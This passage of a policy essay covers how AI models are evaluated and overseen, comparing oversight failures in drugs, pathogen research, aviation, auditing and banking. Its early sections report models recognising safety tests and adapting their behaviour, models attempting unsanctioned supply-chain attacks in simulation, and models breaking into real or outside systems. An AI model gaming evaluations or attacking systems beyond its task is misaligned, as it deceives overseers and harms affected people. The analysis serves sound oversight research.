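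The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time entirely in simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. Their result is good evidence of what Astra will try, but it can't show how often an attack would get past OpenAI's safeguards.

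### Models that recognise tests

Models other than Gemini 4 Argon can also tell when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Of the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. On December 3, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported that OpenAI sees the same trend in its own models.

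Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether recognising one changes their behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39 percent when it didn't. But in one case a model guessed that the "correct" response might be to refuse and went ahead anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

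Evaluators can't rely on models to mention their suspicions, either. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 often recognised tests and didn't always put this into words. So a newer model may do better because of better training or because it recognises the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about which of these explained newer models' better behaviour in replays of the July incident.

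*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation. A developer might argue that the model attacked only because it believed its targets were simulated. But the paper found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for this belief, and that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

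### Experts far apart

Without a reliable measurement, a forum might turn to experts. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists some of their estimates of the chance that humans lose control of superhuman AI. Geoffrey Hinton considers loss of control the default outcome, Yann LeCun thinks the chance is negligible, and Dario Amodei put it at 10 to 20 percent in 2023. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, Amodei's lower figure would be 100 times the limit, while LeCun's estimate would presumably pass.

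Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the kind of average. Suppose nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says 10 percent. The ordinary average is about 1 percent, almost all of it from the tenth expert's estimate. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is about three in a million. The forum would have to choose between two methods whose answers differ by a factor of about 3,000.

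Ord's formula is a more useful way to treat the disagreement. A judge who is 95 percent sure that LeCun is right, but gives Amodei's lower figure a 5 percent chance of being correct, should put the risk at about 0.5 percent, which is still five times the limit. To get below the limit, the judge would have to be at least 99 percent sure that LeCun is right, and the present evidence doesn't support that much confidence. These estimates are a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but because they concern superhuman AI in general, they can't show whether a particular model such as Astra was too dangerous to release.

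### Evidence that should change a judge's mind

A fair judge should give a test result more weight when a dangerous model is less likely to produce it. Suppose the judge starts with a 1 in 100 chance that a model is dangerous, and safe models always pass a test. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 1 in 111. If they can't recognise it and pass just 5 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 2,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

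A few convincing tests are therefore more useful than thousands of obvious ones. The developer could build them from real customers' tasks and, before relying on them, use a method like Li and colleagues' to check whether the model can tell them apart from normal use. Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes suppress its recognition of a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which this made a specially trained model behave as it did with real users. UK AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding, so even a perfectly disguised test could miss it.

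Real incidents should also count for a lot. Several Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, which led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The change went against the company's interest, which makes it more believable. But Anthropic attached no number to either phrase, so a forum couldn't tell whether the risk had crossed its limit.

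### Testing secret evidence

Companies keep much of the best evidence secret, including most of what METR found informative in its November study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why outsiders should check that evidence. In July, the company announced that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts had found three cases in which Claude broke into outside systems. In August, while collecting files for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the mistake itself, but it might not have noticed the missing transcripts if it hadn't been preparing files for METR.

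A forum could test such a search without publishing any transcripts. An independent examiner could hide 20 invented incidents among the real files and count how many the company finds. If it finds 16, it has probably missed about a fifth of the real incidents too, as long as the invented ones are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Secret arguments need someone to argue against them as well as someone to examine them. When British courts hear secret evidence in national security cases, a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, can challenge it on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. A forum could appoint a similar advocate, with technical staff, to argue against a company's confidential safety case. An advocate could also challenge the government's evidence on a company's behalf. In June, one acting for Anthropic could have examined the government's tests of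 Fable 5 while the models were still offline.

If a company refuses to show some evidence even to the forum, the forum could assume the evidence would have hurt the company's case, as courts sometimes do when someone destroys documents. It shouldn't assume this about material the company withholds only from the public, since the company may have good reasons for that.

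## How reviewers have performed in other fields

Special advocates and hidden test incidents can help a reviewer find a problem, but someone still has to act on it. The proposals for AI borrow from fields that have dealt with this for decades. Amodei's proposed agency copies aviation, the plan for AI auditors copies company accounting, and the evaluators now working inside AI companies resemble the examiners inside large banks.

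*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, lists five things overseers need in fields where accidents are rare but very damaging: the ability to carry out reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce their rules. The best-known cases are a biased sample, because successful oversight rarely leads to an inquiry. They still show which of these qualities mattered when something went wrong, and one of the cases is a clear success.

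### Thalidomide

In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been taking for three years. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. By law, the application would take effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

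Kelsey thought the safety studies were too thin. She told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and did this again each time it sent more material. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in people who had taken the drug for months. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy. The company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times to press for approval. In November 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March.

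Thalidomide harmed an estimated 10,000 or more babies worldwide. Officials at the time counted 17 cases in the United States, though survivors think the true number is higher. A drug company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors there for supposed trials. Canada approved the drug and had more than 100 cases in a population a tenth the size, so at Canada's rate the United States would have had over 1,000.

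Kelsey held up thalidomide because the company hadn't shown that it was safe. She hadn't predicted the birth defects, so putting the burden of proof on the company protected people from a harm that nobody had yet identified.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and stopped treating the FDA's silence as approval. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused, but some patients probably died waiting for drugs that would have helped them.

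### Research on dangerous viruses

"Gain-of-function" experiments give a virus or other microbe new abilities. Researchers might make a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. If the altered virus escaped, it could start the kind of pandemic they were trying to prevent. AI companies similarly argue that they must build powerful models to learn how to make them safe.

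In 2014, staff at one federal laboratory accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. That October, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause eventually affected 21 projects. The government planned to spend 12 months working out a new policy (U.S. government, 2014), but took just over three years.

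The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then began reviewing individual projects. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) lists eight criteria, all of which a project had to meet. Two of them were that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk. Reviewers had to apply both criteria before the work began, which no American AI law requires.

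The review group considered only four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, a record kept by ASPR, the HHS office that ran the process. It approved two flu projects in 2018, with changes, and the scientists got their funding in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. It found the riskiest parts of the other two, from 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed, but GAO describes the 2019 decision as an approval with extra safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because HHS doesn't publish proposals it hasn't funded.

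The group could only give advice, but the agency paying for the research never funded anything the group had rejected. The bigger weakness was that the group could review only projects that funding agencies sent it. Agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and HHS never defined how likely that had to be. One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase as more likely than not and others as certain. The first three referrals all came from one of the 27 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported that the government's own biosecurity advisers also thought the definition of an enhanced pandemic pathogen was too narrow. Privately funded researchers didn't need this approval.

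HHS kept the reviewers' names secret, partly because staff had received threats over this kind of research. As a result, GAO couldn't tell whether the group had the expertise it needed. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) objected that HHS had approved the flu experiments without publishing its analysis of their risks and benefits. They accepted secrecy for ordinary grants, where a bad decision only wastes money. For research that could start a pandemic, they wanted the government to publish its assessment, including any dissent, before funding the work.

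A new policy in May 2024 widened the range of studies that needed special review, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the research. The policy never took effect. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update* explains that researchers had to pause any "dangerous gain-of-function" work until then. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, including basic research on new treatments and vaccines.

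The replacement took 441 days. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to a single review body. It addresses several of the old complaints. The government must name the body's members, who may not have conflicts of interest, and the body must report publicly each year. Each year it can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work didn't need review. It should finish each review within 90 days if practicable. The funding agency still makes the decision.

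The policy also changes what reviewers decide. They still receive an assessment of risks and benefits, but their main task is to check that a project isn't in the banned category. A ban is easier to apply consistently if its boundaries are clear, and many scientists think these aren't. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warns that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

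### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. By late 2016, the FAA had handed almost 90% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that the FAA's specialists understood the change. It also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee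 on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing's engineers and managers as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" as one of the main factors. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had to protect the public while working for a company that wanted the aircraft certified quickly.

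The FAA's conduct between the two crashes is more worrying than its original certification of the MAX. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It had the power to ground every MAX in the country but didn't do so until after the second crash, when most other countries already had.

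The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA has since made Boeing wait years for approval of two more versions of the MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and then limited Boeing's production. But in February, experts appointed under the 2020 law found that Boeing could still retaliate against its employees who act for the FAA.

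From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash, even though manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work on their aircraft. This makes it harder to blame delegation alone for the MCAS failure. Delegation is probably safe as long as the regulator knows enough to notice when a delegate is wrong, and the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

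Enron, an energy company, chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 it paid the firm $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. Andersen had permanent offices in Enron's building, could read its books, and could have refused to approve its accounts.

In February 2001, senior partners at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off the Enron audit. Enron went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned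 the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had collapsed.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and fees from listed companies and brokers fund it. The board chooses individual audits to inspect, reads the auditors' files and can punish firms that did poor work. The same law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Under the law, independent directors choose the auditor instead of executives, though the company still pays for the audit.

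There is decent evidence that inspections improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who might be inspected with those who couldn't be. In his 2016 paper, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or had weak financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the results are what one would expect if inspections work.

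Inspecting financial auditors hasn't solved the problem of poor audits. In 2024, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39 percent of the audits they examined, and in 20 percent of those by the four largest firms. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Firms also have a reason to cheat on inspections. KPMG hired former employees of the board and used leaked information to learn which of its audits inspectors would examine, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. An AI overseer with secret tests, like the one Hassabis proposes, would face the same risk of leaks if developers hired its staff.

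### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners read internal reports and question staff all year, and the bank can't send them away. They still miss some problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a set of trades even though one agency had about 65 examiners there. The bank had left important information out of its regular reports to them.

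Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion in two years, and the Federal Reserve moved it to a team for larger banks in 2021. The new team found many of its weaknesses. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had criticised its preparations for sudden withdrawals in 2021 and its management in 2022. They had also started drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement committing the bank to fix some of these problems. On March 9, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10, before the Federal Reserve had finished the agreement.

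In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that its own supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and "did not take sufficient steps" to get the bank to fix the problems they knew about. Some staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before drawing conclusions. The Federal Reserve also had 3 percent fewer supervisors in 2022 than in 2016, although the banking industry's assets had grown by 37 percent.

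Michael Barr, who led the review, partly blamed the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles. KQED describes rule changes in 2019 that spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, along with a shift towards less assertive supervision. Quarles denied that his changes had caused the failure. Barr had an interest in the review's conclusion because he wanted tougher rules, and the Federal Reserve was investigating itself. But the count of unresolved findings doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the 2019 changes.

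Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) reports that Barr promised stronger rules and faster supervision. But the Federal Reserve's priorities soon changed under new leadership, and in late 2025 it announced that it would cut the staff of its central supervision division by about 30 percent.

### The five cases compared

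| Case | Who chose and paid the reviewer | What it could see | Could it refuse? | What it did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | The government | The company's studies, and published reports | Yes, by objecting within 60 days | Kept asking for better evidence | Drugs now need explicit approval |
| Pathogen research | HHS, which also funded the research | Only projects that funders referred | No, it advised the funder | Approved two projects and objected to parts of two | A funding ban and a new review body |
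| 737 MAX | The FAA, but Boeing paid the delegates | Much of what Boeing chose to explain | Yes | Certified the aircraft, and didn't ground it after the first crash | Closer control of delegates |
| Enron | Enron | The company's books, from inside its building | Yes, by not approving the accounts | Approved them | Inspections of auditors and limits on consulting |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Federal and state governments | Almost everything | It could restrict the bank | Recorded problems but didn't force a remedy in time | Promises of faster action, then staff cuts |

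### What carries over to AI

Money explains Andersen's failure well, but not Silicon Valley Bank's, because the bank's examiners didn't depend on it for their income and did find the problems. Kelsey had less information and fewer colleagues than they did. Her great advantage was that the drug stayed off the market while her questions went unanswered, whereas the bank could carry on as usual with 31 findings against it.

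Evaluators at AI companies are in a similar position to the examiners but have fewer powers. METR found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring of training runs, and OpenAI fixed it, but the company would have faced no automatic consequence if it hadn't. A law could set a deadline of, say, 30 days for fixing each serious problem a reviewer finds. A company that missed the deadline couldn't start another run of that kind until the reviewer agreed. It could appeal to a court, but it would gain nothing by replying slowly.

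The same idea would help with the deadlines in current proposals. Kelsey worked under a rule that treated silence as approval, but it did no harm in her case because she could restart the clock whenever the evidence was incomplete. A reviewer with 30 days to test a model needs that power too. To prevent indefinite stalling, the law could require the reviewer to list the missing evidence in writing.

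The pathogen and 737 MAX cases both suggest that a reviewer shouldn't depend on the people under review to say what needs attention. Anthropic decides for itself whether a new model is capable enough to need its own risk analysis at release. An outside body could check a sample of these decisions, as the new pathogen policy allows. There are so few frontier developers that it could probably check every such decision.

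The small number of developers makes other lessons harder to apply. Audit inspectors can compare hundreds of audits and notice which firms are careless, but an AI overseer might see only a few dozen major decisions a year. Severe punishment is also harder to impose. Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms, and a government that depended on one of three or four AI developers might hesitate to shut it down.

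AI companies also release models much faster than Boeing gets aircraft certified. The MAX took about five years, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 five months after Mythos 5. A 90-day review would take more than half of that time, so reviewers would have to reuse most of what they had learned about the previous model. Relying on earlier findings is risky, though. The MAX was the 12th version of the 737, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed, and Boeing presented MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system. An AI developer could similarly describe a new training method as a minor update. Reviewers should therefore retest some abilities from scratch even when the developer says they haven't changed.

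Expertise is scarcer in AI than in any of these fields, so an AI agency would be tempted to delegate as the FAA did, and at first it might have to. It could at least choose the delegates itself, pay them from a common fund and keep enough specialists of its own to repeat some of their work. Even then, its staff would lack an advantage Kelsey had, because pharmacologists already knew how to test whether a drug was toxic, while AI researchers are still arguing about whether a model behaves well in a test because it has recognised the test.

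It will also be hard to find out whether an AI reviewer was right to refuse. The world learned that Kelsey was right from what happened in other countries that had sold thalidomide. Nobody knows whether the pathogen reviewers prevented an outbreak by objecting to the 2019 and 2024 projects, because the experiments they objected to didn't go ahead. If a regulator blocks a dangerous model and no one else builds a similar one, the public will see only the lost benefits, and the company will say that the danger was imaginary. The regulator will struggle to rebut that unless it has published its reasons.
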